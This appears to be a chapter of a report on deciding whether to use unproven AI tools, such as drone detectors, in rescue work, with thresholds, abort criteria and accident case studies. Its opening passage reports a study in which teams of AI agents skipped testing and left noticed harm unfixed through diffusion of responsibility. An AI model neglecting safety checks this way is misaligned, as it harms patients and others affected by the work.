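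With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 35 to 36 points for two other models and at most about five for the remaining two. The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often and were less likely to try to fix harm they noticed. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84% of the gap.

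The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. The share of cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team. Peer review and a group chat didn't reliably help.

The effect may not be as large in rescue work, because the task forced a conflict between safety and cost and all the models came from Anthropic. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were only 3 to 17 points, with Mythos Preview showing the smallest. Still, a good test result for one agent is weak evidence about how a team of agents will perform, so the team needs its own test.

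In the flood search, one agent might open the pictures, another look for people and a third write the summary. Each could do its part without detecting that two blocks are missing. The commander should give one person the job of checking the summary against the list of blocks and the authority to hold it back.

### A fallback that can start at once

In the flood search, the fallback is to search every block by hand, which takes four hours, but only if all the searchers are available. Suppose there are 24 searchers and six are following up the detector's marks. The other 18 would need 4 × 24 ÷ 18 hours, or five hours and 20 minutes. With six hours of daylight, the team's spare time would fall from two hours to 40 minutes.

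The changeover would use up the remaining 40 minutes if the team took five minutes to notice that the detector had failed, ten to tell the crews and 25 to print maps and assign blocks. Printing the maps and assigning the blocks before the drone takes off would save 25 minutes. The plan should also specify who will call back the six searchers and how to reach them if the main radio channel fails. The abort criteria should include the latest time to switch back.

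The team needs to practise the fallback as well as plan it. During an exercise, the leader can switch off the detector without warning and time how long each crew takes to start on the right block. Someone should also keep a paper list of the blocks already searched, because the crews can't take over properly if the only record is on a dead laptop.

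## Weighing an unproven tool against doing without it

When a flood has arrived and a detector has passed some of its tests but not enough of them, both using it and going without it may lead to deaths. A crew that can return to searching by hand within minutes risks less by trying the detector than a crew that can't.

### The break-even rule

Four quantities describe the choice. *p* is the chance that the tool helps in this event, and *G* is the gain if it does. *H* is the harm if it misleads. *C* is the cost in attention and crew time, which the team pays either way. In the flood search, the natural unit for *G*, *H* and *C* is the number of people found before dark, compared with the baseline. On average, using the detector changes that number by

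*pG* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *C*

The detector is worth using if the result is above zero. Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*G* + *H*) > *H* + *C*, so the team should use it if

*p* > (*H* + *C*) ÷ (*G* + *H*)

Suppose a helpful detector leads crews to two more people, a misleading one makes them miss three, and running it means finding half a person fewer on average because the drone team could be searching instead. The detector is then worth using if the probability that it helps is above a threshold of 3.5 ÷ 5, or 0.70. If the team has a good fallback and a misleading detector makes them miss only half a person on average, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.40. The team can then justify using the same detector while being much less sure that it helps.

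Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises anyone comparing costs and benefits to vary the uncertain inputs and see whether the answer changes. The table does this with invented numbers.

| Situation | *G* | *H* | *C* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Fallback ready | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Fallback ready, but searchers stand idle for it | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
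| False alarms swamp the operator | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Running the detector costs all it could gain | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Crews would find almost nobody unaided | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Doctors face a similar choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic rule, which is to treat if the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. This is the break-even rule with *C* set to zero. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they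 start chemotherapy.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the payoff. A rescue team would do this if it set *G* to the average result of all its exercises, since that average already includes the searches where the detector failed. *G* should be the average gain in only the searches where the detector helped.

*H* needs similar care, because a tool that doesn't help may make no difference rather than cause harm. Suppose the detector helps in half of all searches, misleads in a tenth and makes no difference in the rest. The average harm when it doesn't help is 0.1 × 3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6, which gives a threshold of about 0.42. A team that set *H* to 3, the harm when the detector misleads, would get a threshold of 0.70 and reject the detector, although using it would find 0.2 more people per search on average.

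### Estimating *p* from thin evidence

A vendor's accuracy figure can't be used as *p*, because an accurate mark doesn't help if it comes late or if the crews would have reached the same person anyway. Comparing searches run with and without the tool gives better evidence, but few teams have many to compare.

Suppose crews with the detector did better than crews without it in four of the five invented test searches described earlier. A detector that helps in only a third of searches could produce that record by luck, and one that nearly always helps could produce it too. Both thresholds, 0.40 and 0.70, fall between those two rates.

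The team still has to choose a value for *p*. One convention adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the record, which gives 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. A sceptic might add one success and two failures, which gives 5 ÷ 8, or 0.63. Only the first estimate meets a threshold of 0.70 for launching the drone, but both meet a threshold of 0.40. Preparing the fallback can therefore let the team decide without agreeing on *p*, which nobody has the evidence to settle.

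The team should also lower *p*, perhaps by a lot, if today's water and light differ from those in the five searches.

For a single decision, an estimate of 0.71 leads to the same choice whether it comes from five searches or five hundred, but the estimate from five is easier to improve. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold applies when no further test is available. If the team can take five minutes to fly the drone over a few volunteers on a nearby roof as a test, they should probably do that first.

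### Harms that an average hides

*H*, the harm from a false lead, depends on whether the team can undo a mistake. In *The principles of managing risks to the public*, the UK government promises precaution where harm may be irreversible. That gives little guidance in a rescue, because a death from waiting is as irreversible as a death from a false lead. But a commander who moves a block up the search list can move it back, whereas a boat sent down a fast channel may not get back upstream before dark. *H* might be 0.5 for reordering the list and 3 for sending the boat. With *p* at 0.6, the same detector is then good enough to reorder the list but not to send the boat.

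An average harm of three people might mean three people every time or thirty people one time in ten. The break-even rule treats these the same, but many people would not. HSE considers society more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A team that shares this aversion should look at the worst outcome separately before relying on the average.

The sum also doesn't show who loses. Detectors find people in the open more easily than people under branches. Suppose a helpful detector leads crews to three more people in the open but, by drawing boats away, to one fewer under the trees. *G* is still two, but one person who would have been rescued without the detector is not, and nobody asked that person. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, Wolff treats the conditions under which one person may expose another to risk as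 a basic moral issue, and argues that current forms of quantified risk assessment are inadequate.

Regulators make some allowance for this. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* sets the limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the good of society. A rescue team can't apply these limits directly, because they are guidelines for industry and someone on a roof in a flood already faces far worse odds. But the tenfold difference reflects a judgement about fairness that the break-even rule leaves out.

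One way to include it is to give imposed harm extra weight. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a similar weight to their medical rule for patients who mind the harms of treatment more than those of the disease. If the flood team counts *H* double, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 6.5 ÷ 8, or 0.81. There is no single correct weight, but a team that picks one before the flood can't adjust it to suit the answer it wants. The team can also protect the people under the trees directly by keeping one crew on the original search order.

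Rescuers, unlike victims, chose dangerous work, have trained for it and can ask questions before they set out. But their consent has limits. In HSE's *Heroism in the fire and rescue service*, an act counts as heroic only if firefighters decide on it themselves and are unlikely to put others at serious risk. In one of its case studies, an officer climbs into a grain silo to reach a colleague who is running out of air. He has first worked out that the two firefighters left outside will be under no pressure to follow him.

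A commander who orders a boat into fast water because of a detector's mark puts the crew at risk. The crew should at least be told that the mark came from an unproven tool. The commander should also record the danger to the crew separately from the benefit to victims, because a single total would hide the danger.

### The fire service doctrine

Fire services have a rule for risks to rescuers. The City of Phoenix's rule is that crews will "risk our lives a lot, in a calculated manner, to save savable lives". B Shifter's *Why risk management matters* (2025), a fire service podcast, credits the model to Brunacini and adds that crews should risk a little for property and nothing for what is already lost. The International Association of Fire Chiefs' *Rules of Engagement for Firefighter Survival* takes the same position. The British version, in the National Fire Chiefs Council's *The foundation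 for incident command* (2024, since archived by the council), also allows crews to take high risks to stop an incident from escalating quickly.

Under both the doctrine and the break-even rule, a larger possible gain justifies a larger risk, and nothing justifies sending a crew when nobody can be saved. In the break-even rule, *G* is then zero and the threshold becomes (*H* + *C*) ÷ *H*, which is never below 1, so no tool is good enough to justify the risk.

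They differ on property. If a team put a money value on everything, a sufficiently expensive warehouse could justify a serious risk to a firefighter's life, but the doctrine would not allow that risk for any warehouse. The doctrine is also vaguer, and Firehouse's *Justifying Risk on the Fireground* (2024) asks what "a little" and "a lot" mean. It concerns danger to rescuers and offers no guidance on shifting danger among victims, which is mostly what a detector does when it reorders a search.

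Another difference is that the break-even rule can use a 10% chance of saving someone, but a crew that has to decide yes or no whether that person is "savable" may answer no. Fire Engineering's *Fire Conditions vs. Victim Survival* suggests that firefighters have been too pessimistic. It draws on a survey in which firefighters report their own rescues. Of the people they brought out of buildings that were more than 75% on fire, as seen from the outside, 34% survived. Where there was fire at the victim's location, 236 of 498 (47%) survived, although many firefighters had learned that such people had almost no chance.

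These percentages cover people whom crews reached and then chose to report, so they don't give the odds for someone in a building that nobody has searched. *Applying Analytics to Fireground Rescue* (Phan and Brodin, 2026) gives later figures from the same survey, with 69% survival when the search began before crews had knocked down the fire and 44% when it began afterwards. Part of that gap may arise because crews can enter milder fires sooner. Even so, the survey refutes the belief that heavy fire always means nobody is alive.

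"No survivors" is therefore the most dangerous output an AI tool could give. Under the doctrine, crews risk nothing for people who are already lost, so one wrong label could end a search. A model trained on firefighters' past judgements might well learn their pessimism. The flood team's rule against using the detector to clear a block is also sound for burning buildings.

### As low as reasonably practicable

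British safety law adds a duty to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 case about a coal mine, Edwards v. National Coal Board. HSE explains that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Fire services have safety duties with the same qualification, according to NFCC's *Health and safety management*. Minutes of an HSE (2026) board meeting confirm that employers' duty to manage risks covers their use of AI.

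Like the break-even rule, ALARP as HSE applies it compares each option with the present situation, which for a rescue team is the baseline. Unlike that rule, it is deliberately biased towards safety. Suppose a spare radio link for the drone costs $5,000 and the team values the reduction in risk at $2,000. On a plain comparison, the team would not buy the link. Under the rules of thumb that HSE lists, costs can be up to three times the benefits when the risk is to workers, so the team should buy it. For the public, the factor is 2 at low risk and 10 at high risk. HSE has no formula for "gross" disproportion, and these factors go back to a 1987 inquiry into a nuclear power station. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from the British nuclear regulator ONR, still starts from 10 for high risks. The HSE guidelines date from 2001, and HSE (2025) is reviewing them.

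The bias applies to money and trouble, but it would be a mistake to apply it when a safeguard leads to deaths. Suppose the team takes someone off a boat to double-check the detector's marks. The check saves 0.5 people on average, but the short-handed boat finds 0.6 fewer. A team that allowed a factor of 3 would accept the check and lose more people than it saved. HSE avoids this by reducing a measure's benefit by any risk it transfers to other people, if the risk it reduces and the risk it transfers come from the same hazard. Here both come from the flood, so the check does more harm than good and the team should drop it.

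ALARP still applies after a team has used the break-even rule. The detector passes that rule, with *p* at 0.75 and a threshold of 0.70. But if printing maps beforehand would cut *H* from 3 to 0.5, a few minutes' work would save 0.25 × 2.5, or about 0.6 people per search, and a team that launched the drone without printing them would fail the ALARP test. Teams must also follow ordinary good practice even when the calculation favours the tool, because HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis as the only argument.

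### The value of learning

So far the sum includes only the people in today's flood. Using a detector today also leaves a record that may help in later floods. If that benefit is worth *L*, in the same units, the threshold becomes (*H* + *C* − *L*) ÷ (*G* + *H*). With the starting numbers and an *L* of 1, the threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

There is a good argument for counting *L*, because people in next year's flood matter as much as people in this one, and if every team waits for proof from real emergencies, nobody will ever produce it. But a record is useful only if it could change a later decision. The team's estimate of *p* was 0.71 after five searches. A success in the sixth would raise it to 0.75, and a failure would lower it to 0.63. If the threshold is 0.70, the sixth search is informative because a failure would take the detector out of use. The team would keep using the detector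 after either result if the threshold were 0.40. Whatever the threshold, a team learns very little if it doesn't write down what happened.

The objection is that the people on the roofs would bear extra risk to make other people safer. They haven't agreed to this, and most will never benefit. With an *L* of 3.5, the formula's threshold is zero, so the team could use a detector that was certain to mislead. ONR accepts a temporary rise in risk at a nuclear site to reach a much lower risk later, but the workers and neighbours who bear the rise often stand to gain from the later reduction. Ethics rules for trials in outbreaks deal with the same conflict.

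Shadow running avoids most of this conflict because the crews search exactly as they would have without the tool. Current victims lose only the help the drone team could have given elsewhere, which may be close to nothing if the drone would otherwise go unused. If its pilot would otherwise be in a boat, victims lose meaningful help, and the team should wait for a quieter day.

Learning how commanders respond to the marks still requires real use, but the objection seems strong enough to rule out counting *L* towards the threshold for that use. The team should act on the detector's marks only if *p* passes the threshold without *L*. It should use *L* for smaller decisions, such as whether to spare someone to keep the log, or which plan to choose when two are equally good for the people in the water.

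### Novelty, desperation and the opposite error

People who estimate these numbers during an emergency are likely to make predictable errors. A new tool usually comes with an impressive demonstration and a colleague who believes in it, which leads people to overestimate *p* and *G*. They tend to leave out *C* altogether, because demonstrations don't show a crew spending an hour chasing debris. The team can ask someone with no stake in the tool to write down all four numbers before the season starts.

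Desperation makes people underestimate the baseline, which is how many people crews would find without the tool. "We have nothing to lose" is a good argument when it is true, as in the last row of the table, where crews would find almost nobody unaided and a *p* of 0.15 is enough. But it is easy to say in any bad flood, even one where crews would find most people by hand and so have a great deal to lose.

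Fear of regret can push people toward using an unproven tool or away from it. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, written cases and told them at what probability treatment was justified. Fewer chose to treat when that threshold was higher, as the calculation predicts, but a model that also included intuition and expected regret matched their choices better. In the field, a commander can launch a tool too readily for fear of having failed to help, or leave a useful one in its case for fear of causing harm by trusting it. The survey was small and the patients were imaginary, so it doesn't show how large either effect would be on a riverbank.

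Excessive caution often means holding a new tool to a standard that the current method would fail. In the invented test searches, crews without the detector missed 13 of 50 people, or 26%. If a county refused any detector unless crews using it missed fewer than 1%, it would reject one that cut misses to 13% and keep a method that misses twice as many.

Some extra caution about a new tool is reasonable, because crews know how their own searches go wrong but don't yet know how the detector does. That uncertainty justifies using a larger *H* and testing for silent failures, but it doesn't justify leaving the manual search unmeasured.

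## Go, no-go and abort criteria

A detector that was worth launching at noon may not be worth using at two o'clock, because rain has set in or half its marks have turned out to be debris. The commander won't rework the break-even rule in the field every time something changes, so the team should turn the rule into a few conditions that people can check at a glance. A *go/no-go criterion* is a condition that must hold before the team uses the tool, and an *abort criterion* is a condition that ends its use. The team sets both before the emergency, when nobody is yet hoping for a particular answer.

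### What a criterion needs

Each criterion needs a measurable quantity, a threshold, a named person who watches the quantity, a named person who can call the stop, and an action that follows. "Stop if the video link becomes unreliable" has almost none of these. Two people can look at the same flickering screen and disagree about whether the link is unreliable, and each may expect the other to speak up.

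| Poor wording | Problem | Better wording (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't fly in bad weather | Everyone has a different idea of "bad" | If the gauge reads 8 m/s or more, Lee lands the drone and radios "detector off" |
| Monitor the detector's accuracy | No threshold, and nothing follows | If four of the last twelve reports were false, Amir calls the stop and crews return to the block list |
| Consider a hand search if results are poor | The commander can go on considering until dark | At 1 hour 30 minutes, Chen orders the hand search |
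| Someone should watch the river | Nobody in particular has the job | Dana radios the river level every ten minutes; if a report doesn't come, crews on low ground leave |

The card should identify people by name rather than job title, because at a change of shift "the duty officer" can mean two people, or nobody for ten minutes. It should have a blank space for each name, which the team fills in at the start of every shift.

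The person watching an abort criterion should usually also have the authority to call the stop, because each extra person who relays the message adds delay. But a drone operator busy following up a promising mark may not look at the wind gauge, so someone else should watch any quantity the operator is likely to neglect.

### The latest abort time

Suppose the commander holds the crews back and lets the drone search first, so that the detector replaces the hand search for a while. If the detector then fails, the crews still need enough daylight to do the whole job themselves. The last moment at which the commander can switch back is

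latest abort time = time left − duration of the fallback − handover

The flood team has six hours of light, and a hand search takes four. Its rehearsed handover takes 15 minutes with the maps already printed, but the team allows 30 to be safe. The latest abort time is therefore 6 − 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 hours after the start.

Any error in the time estimates changes the latest abort time by the same amount. If the hand search actually takes five hours, the latest abort time falls from 90 minutes to 30. If only 18 of the 24 searchers are free, the hand search takes five hours and 20 minutes, and the commander has ten minutes to decide. Using the slowest hand search time from the team's exercises is safer than using the average.

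The commander has to give the order by that time, so any discussion must start earlier. If the detector fails after 1.5 hours, some blocks will still be unsearched at dark whatever anyone does. A misleading tool therefore does more harm at that point than at launch, and by the break-even rule the team needs to be more confident to continue than it did to start. But people tend to relax once a tool has been running for an hour. The plan should therefore make the hand search the default, so that crews set out at 1.5 hours unless the commander gives a new order to wait.

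The latest abort time moves back if some crews finish blocks by hand in the meantime. If they have finished a quarter of the blocks, the rest take three hours, and the latest abort time becomes 6 − 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 hours. Blocks that only the drone has covered don't count, because the team doesn't let the detector clear a block.

Running both methods in parallel removes the latest abort time. If the crews start searching by hand at once while the drone flies ahead, the fallback is already under way, and the commander can switch off the detector at any minute without interrupting the hand search. The team then has to watch how much time the crews spend on false marks, since each crew has only two hours to spare. Running both methods also takes more people. The flood team can do it because its drone team is separate from its search crews. A team with enough people for only one method still has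 to keep to the latest abort time.

### Rocket launches

Space agencies have written such criteria for decades. The weather rules for NASA's Artemis II moon mission, which Local 10's *NASA Artemis II* (2026) reproduces, begin with "Do not launch if". One forbids a launch if the flight path comes within 10 nautical miles of a detached anvil cloud, a thunderstorm's flat top that has drifted away from the storm. The exceptions also depend on measurements, such as temperature and the time since the last lightning. Digital Trends counts 17 "do not launch" criteria for the earlier Artemis I, including a wait of at least 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path.

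Lightning strikes on Apollo XII and Atlas/Centaur-67 prompted the lightning rules. Both rockets triggered the lightning as they climbed. Apollo XII recovered, but Atlas/Centaur-67 was lost. NASA's lightning standard reports no further strikes on launch vehicles since the rules came into rigorous use. That record suggests the rules work, but it doesn't show how many safe launches they have delayed.

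The rules also cover cases where nobody is sure. According to the US Space Force, launch weather officers must be "clear and convinced" that a rocket breaks none of the ten lightning rules before they give a "go". An officer whose instrument has failed presumably can't give one. A field team can do the same by treating a missing reading as one that breaks a rule.

No list covers every hazard. For Artemis I, NASA had its weather team report any unlisted danger to the launch director, who would decide. A rescue team needs a similar line on its card so that no one ignores an unlisted hazard, such as a collapsing bridge.

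A rescue team should copy the wording of launch rules but take its thresholds from its own tests. NASA can set launch limits that it calls broadly conservative because a rocket can usually fly another day, but people stranded on roofs can't wait for better weather.

### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Airlines have a similar rule for landing. By a set height, the aircraft must be within limits on things like speed, descent rate and runway alignment. If it isn't, the approach is *unstable* and the crew must *go around*, which means climbing away and trying again.

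Pilots rarely obey this rule. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) found that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews land after 95 to 97% of these instead of going around.

Nearly all the others must land safely, because airline accidents are far rarer than that. Each safe landing gives the crew a little more reason to think the rule doesn't matter. Yet about 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing. According to a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft leave the runway, a go-around would have prevented 83% of them. That figure is a judgement made in hindsight, but Blajev and Curtis found similar results across several studies.

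They also found that just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach that went wrong only in the last seconds. A single check at a fixed height can't catch those. A field tool likewise still needs checking after it meets the "go" criteria at launch.

Pilots have several reasons for continuing an unstable approach. In a survey of 2,340 pilots, Blajev and Curtis found that pilots consider the limits unrealistic. Crews who continued an unstable approach also discussed threats less than crews who went around, according to FlightGlobal, and scored lower on all nine of the survey's measures of awareness. The pilots answered from memory, and those who broke a rule may remember the flight differently from those who followed it.

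Psychologists call the tendency to stay with a plan after conditions have changed *plan-continuation bias*, and pilots call it "press-on-itis". An earlier Flight Safety Foundation study, which Blajev and Curtis cite, identified it in 42% of 76 accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. Crews began a go-around in only 17% of the 76. The study included only flights that went wrong, so it can't show how often pressing on ends well.

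The aviation site Code7700 adds that the more limits pilots exceed, the less likely they are to recognise that an approach is unstable. If so, people are worst at noticing the need to stop when it is greatest, which is a strong argument for having someone else, or an automatic alarm, announce that a limit has been exceeded. Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts could be the most effective single remedy.

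Stopping can also be dangerous. Crews report that about one go-around (abandoned landing) in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, partly because they rarely fly one. Blajev and Curtis therefore want crews to go around only when landing is the greater risk, and they proposed new limits for airlines to test. A rescue team faces the same problem if its thresholds are so tight that crews keep switching methods, or so loose that nobody has practised switching.

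### Trigger points and the Colorado fire deaths

Wildland firefighters use *trigger points*. A crew agrees beforehand to leave as soon as the fire reaches a certain ridge or road, or the wind reaches a certain speed. The ridge or road expresses the latest abort time as a distance, so it must be far enough away to give the crew time to escape. If a fire might travel at 3 miles an hour, and the crew needs 40 minutes to reach safe ground and wants 20 to spare, the trigger point must be at least 3 miles away.

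In both the Colorado entrapment of 27 June 2026, which killed four firefighters, and the loss of the submersible Titan three years earlier, signs of danger appeared in time but didn't lead anyone to stop. AI was not at fault in either case.

The Colorado crew of five went into remote country at 9:36 a.m. to fight two small fires about eight miles east of two others, The Colorado Sun (2026) reports. Shortly after 12:30, a fire to the west began to spread rapidly. It covered just under 7.5 miles in two hours and 43 minutes, according to KUNC's *'I've never fought fire in that kind of wind before'* (2026), which summarises the federal investigation. The crew reported flames nearby just before 3 p.m. A helicopter came for them but couldn't land in the smoke, according to WFAE's *When tragedy strikes, America's wildland firefighters ask*. At 3:19 the five got into their fire shelters. Three died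 there and a fourth died in July.

The fire averaged about 2.7 miles an hour, so a trigger point four miles from the crew would have given them roughly an hour and a half. But somebody would have had to see the fire pass that point and know where the crew was. Investigators found that nobody had the job of mapping crews against the fires' paths, so those in charge didn't realise the fire was heading for the crew, the Associated Press reports. People had seen a large fire to the west three and a half hours before it trapped the crew. Dispatchers, many of them trainees, were tracking up to 16 aircraft at once and felt unable to broadcast the scheduled 10 a.m. weather forecast.

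KUNC reports that the crew believed an aircraft overhead was monitoring the main fire and would warn them. But that aircraft had left at 2:30 to refuel, and crosswinds kept its replacement on the ground. Because of a radio problem, updates on the crew's position were also going to an air team at another fire 30 miles away.

A crew can guard against losing its watcher unnoticed by having the watcher report at fixed intervals and agreeing to withdraw if a report doesn't come. If reports had been due every ten minutes, one would have been missed by 2:40, which was 39 minutes before the crew deployed their shelters. Nobody can say whether that would have been long enough to escape. The only quick way out was by helicopter, and the fire was destroying the visibility needed to fly. The investigators concluded that no single decision or failure fully explained the deaths.

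People still disagree about whether the crew should have gone. Dave Calkin, a former federal fire scientist, praised the report's description of events but told KJZZ's *'Should we have stopped?'* (2026) that it never addressed when the crew should have stopped. He thinks they should not have started that day. Brian Fennessy, head of the US Wildland Fire Service, told NPR that the fires were close to two cities and that a less aggressive response would have carried extreme risk. A written limit on forecast wind wouldn't settle this disagreement, but someone would have to discuss it before the helicopter takes off.

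### Titan

The Titan carried paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. It imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board. The middle of its hull was carbon fibre, an unusual material for such depths, and its operator, OceanGate, didn't know how many dives the hull would survive. The company relied on sensors to warn it. Microphones counted the sounds of breaking fibres, and strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed under pressure.

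In July 2022, as the Titan surfaced from its 80th dive, the people on board heard a loud bang. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* compares readings from one strain gauge before and after the bang. In an intact hull, strain should rise in proportion to depth. On a dive in August 2021, strain rose 21% faster in the first 300 m than over the whole dive. On a dive four days after the bang, it rose 98% faster.

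The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) concludes that layers of the hull had probably separated and that OceanGate should have taken the vessel out of service immediately. The US Coast Guard (2025) calls the readings "a red flag to stop all dive operations". OceanGate made two more dives to the Titanic that month and later a shallower one. The hull failed on dive 88, eleven months later, after further damage of unknown cause.

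OceanGate's director of engineering noticed a shift in the strain readings and told the chief executive, Stockton Rush. Rush decided that the submersible had moved in its frame. The shift was hard to judge because OceanGate plotted strain against time. The shift was obvious when investigators plotted the same readings against depth.

OceanGate had something in place for every part of a criterion, but each part was defective.

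| Part | What OceanGate had |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Strain, plotted in a way that hid the change |
| Threshold | Green, yellow and red limits for sound, based on earlier hulls made by a different method; no standard process for judging problem readings |
| Watcher | The crew inside, with no audible alarm; the ship above received no sensor data |
| Person who could stop | The pilot during a dive; between dives, a director of engineering, until the post fell vacant in 2023 |
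| Action | An understanding among pilots that red meant abort; no procedure for investigating damage |

The vacant post of director of engineering may have mattered most. In 2019, an earlier director refused to sign off the first Titan hull, which blocked that year's expedition. The Coast Guard reports that the refusal angered Rush and that the director lost the job over it. On the last dive, Rush was both chief executive and pilot, so the person who could stop the dive also had the most to lose by stopping it.

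The Jerusalem Post, reporting on the Coast Guard's findings, notes that the company never aborted a dive because of a monitoring alert. The absence of alerts was poor evidence that the hull was undamaged. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the damaged hull never produced the kind of sound that would have set off an alert, and the Canadian investigators found that a dead microphone showed no data.

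A warning also has to come early enough to act on. The Titan took about two and a half hours to descend to the wreck, and OceanGate never tested whether the microphones would give enough notice to get back to the surface. OceanGate had eleven months' notice from the strain readings and could have acted on them while the submersible was on deck.

### When an expert wants to break a rule

One objection to fixed limits is that they discard expert judgement. An experienced pilot may know that a slightly fast approach to a long, dry runway will end well, and the hundreds of safe landings after unstable approaches suggest that such pilots are usually right. In the flood, the picture might fall 61 seconds behind, one second over the limit, just as the detector marks a family on a roof, and it would be foolish to switch the detector off then.

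A team can allow for this by letting people deviate from a limit if a second person approves and somebody records the reason. Having to give a reason aloud should make it harder to drift past a limit without noticing, as many pilots seem to do. The aviation studies don't test this arrangement, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone.

Only a decision to carry on should need a second person's approval, and anyone should be free to stop early. The second person should not be running the tool or work for the person who is asking, because they must be able to refuse safely. If they don't answer within a minute or two, the team switches the tool off. Each deviation should lapse after a short time, say 20 minutes, so that it doesn't become routine.

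Approval can't extend the latest abort time, because that time is calculated by subtraction. Even if two people agree to ignore it, they won't finish before dark. It changes only if the facts used to calculate it change, such as when another crew arrives.

The team can also use the records to find limits that need work. If crews override the same limit at every search, it may be too strict, and people who get used to ignoring one line on a card may start to ignore the rest. But a few harmless overrides are weak evidence. After five in a row, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation used for a detector with a clean test record. The team should change the limit between emergencies, after more testing. It also needs honest records, which is why Blajev and Curtis advise airline managers to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew.

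### The card for the flood search

The flood team runs the detector alongside the hand search, so its card has no latest abort time. All the numbers are invented.

| Quantity | Go | Stop | Watches and calls the stop | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image resolution | 2.5 cm per pixel or finer | Coarser than 3 cm in three pictures running | Drone operator | Detector off; discard marks from those pictures |
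| Link | Clock in the picture within 10 seconds of the operator's watch | More than 60 seconds behind | Drone operator | Detector off; drone returns |
| Weather | Dry, wind below 7 m/s | Rain on the lens, or wind of 8 m/s | Drone operator | Land the drone |
| Crew | 24 searchers and a separate checker present | Fewer than 18 searching by hand, or no checker | Deputy commander | Searchers following marks return to the block list |
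| Marks awaiting review | None | 15 | Checker | Pause the detector until the operator catches up |
| Correct detections | Detector marks a dummy on a test roof | Fewer than 75% of the last 12 spot-checked reports correct, or the dummy missed | Checker | Detector off for the day |
| Time lost to false marks | None | 90 minutes for any one crew | Deputy commander | That crew ignores further marks |

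Three rules belong below the table. A missing reading counts as a stop. Work may continue past a limit only if the commander and the safety officer both agree; the deputy writes down the time and the reason. After a stop, the detector may restart once every "go" condition has held for 15 minutes, unless it is off for the day.

The "go" limits for resolution, link and wind are stricter than the "stop" limits. If the team used 8 m/s for both wind limits, the drone would have to land and take off repeatedly whenever the wind fluctuated around that speed.

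The resolution limit lets an operator without special training make a decision that would otherwise need an expert, because they only have to read a number. After Hurricane Helene, researchers withheld a damage model's output because they recognised that the pictures were too coarse. At 3 cm per pixel, a person 1.7 m tall is about 57 pixels long.

The minimum crew of 18 is based on the time needed for the hand search. The search takes 24 people four hours, so 16 people would need six hours and finish only at dark, while 18 would have a small margin.

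The 75% floor comes from the time crews can spare. Suppose the team expects about 24 reports and each wasted trip takes 20 minutes. If one crew had to make every trip, six false reports, a quarter of the total, would use up its two spare hours. The floor applies to reports that the operator has already reviewed. If it applied to raw marks, it would stop a good detector where there are few survivors, because most of the marks would be debris. For each spot check, the checker looks at a second, closer picture or asks the crew what they found.

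Under stress, counting false reports is easier than working out percentages. If fewer than 75% of 12 reports are correct, at least four are false, so the checker can call the stop at the fourth false report without waiting for the twelfth report. If 90% of reports are correct, this rule would wrongly stop the detector in about 3% of sets of twelve. If only half are correct, it would fail to stop the detector in about 7% of sets. Both figures assume independent reports, so six reports of the same floating jacket should count as one.

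The floor doesn't measure misses. The dummy on the roof is a sufficient check for them as long as crews search every block by hand. If crews began to skip unmarked blocks, the card would also need a limit on misses.

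## Preparing operators to work under time pressure

The stop card relies on a drone operator and a checker to notice when the detector's marks are wrong. A human check is a safeguard only if the person has the time to do it, the information to form a separate view and the authority to act on that view. The card covers authority by naming who may stop the detector, but the team still has to provide the time and information and train people to use them.

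### A budget for checking

Checking fits into an operator's hour only if

outputs per hour × minutes per check ≤ minutes free for checking

Suppose the flood detector marks 120 pictures an hour and the operator takes 20 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 40 minutes, but flying the drone, reading the wind gauge and talking to the commander take 25 minutes of the hour, which leaves only 35 for review. After an hour, 15 pictures, or five minutes' work, are still waiting, which is the card's limit for pausing the detector. By then a newly marked picture waits almost nine minutes for review, close to its ten-minute deadline.

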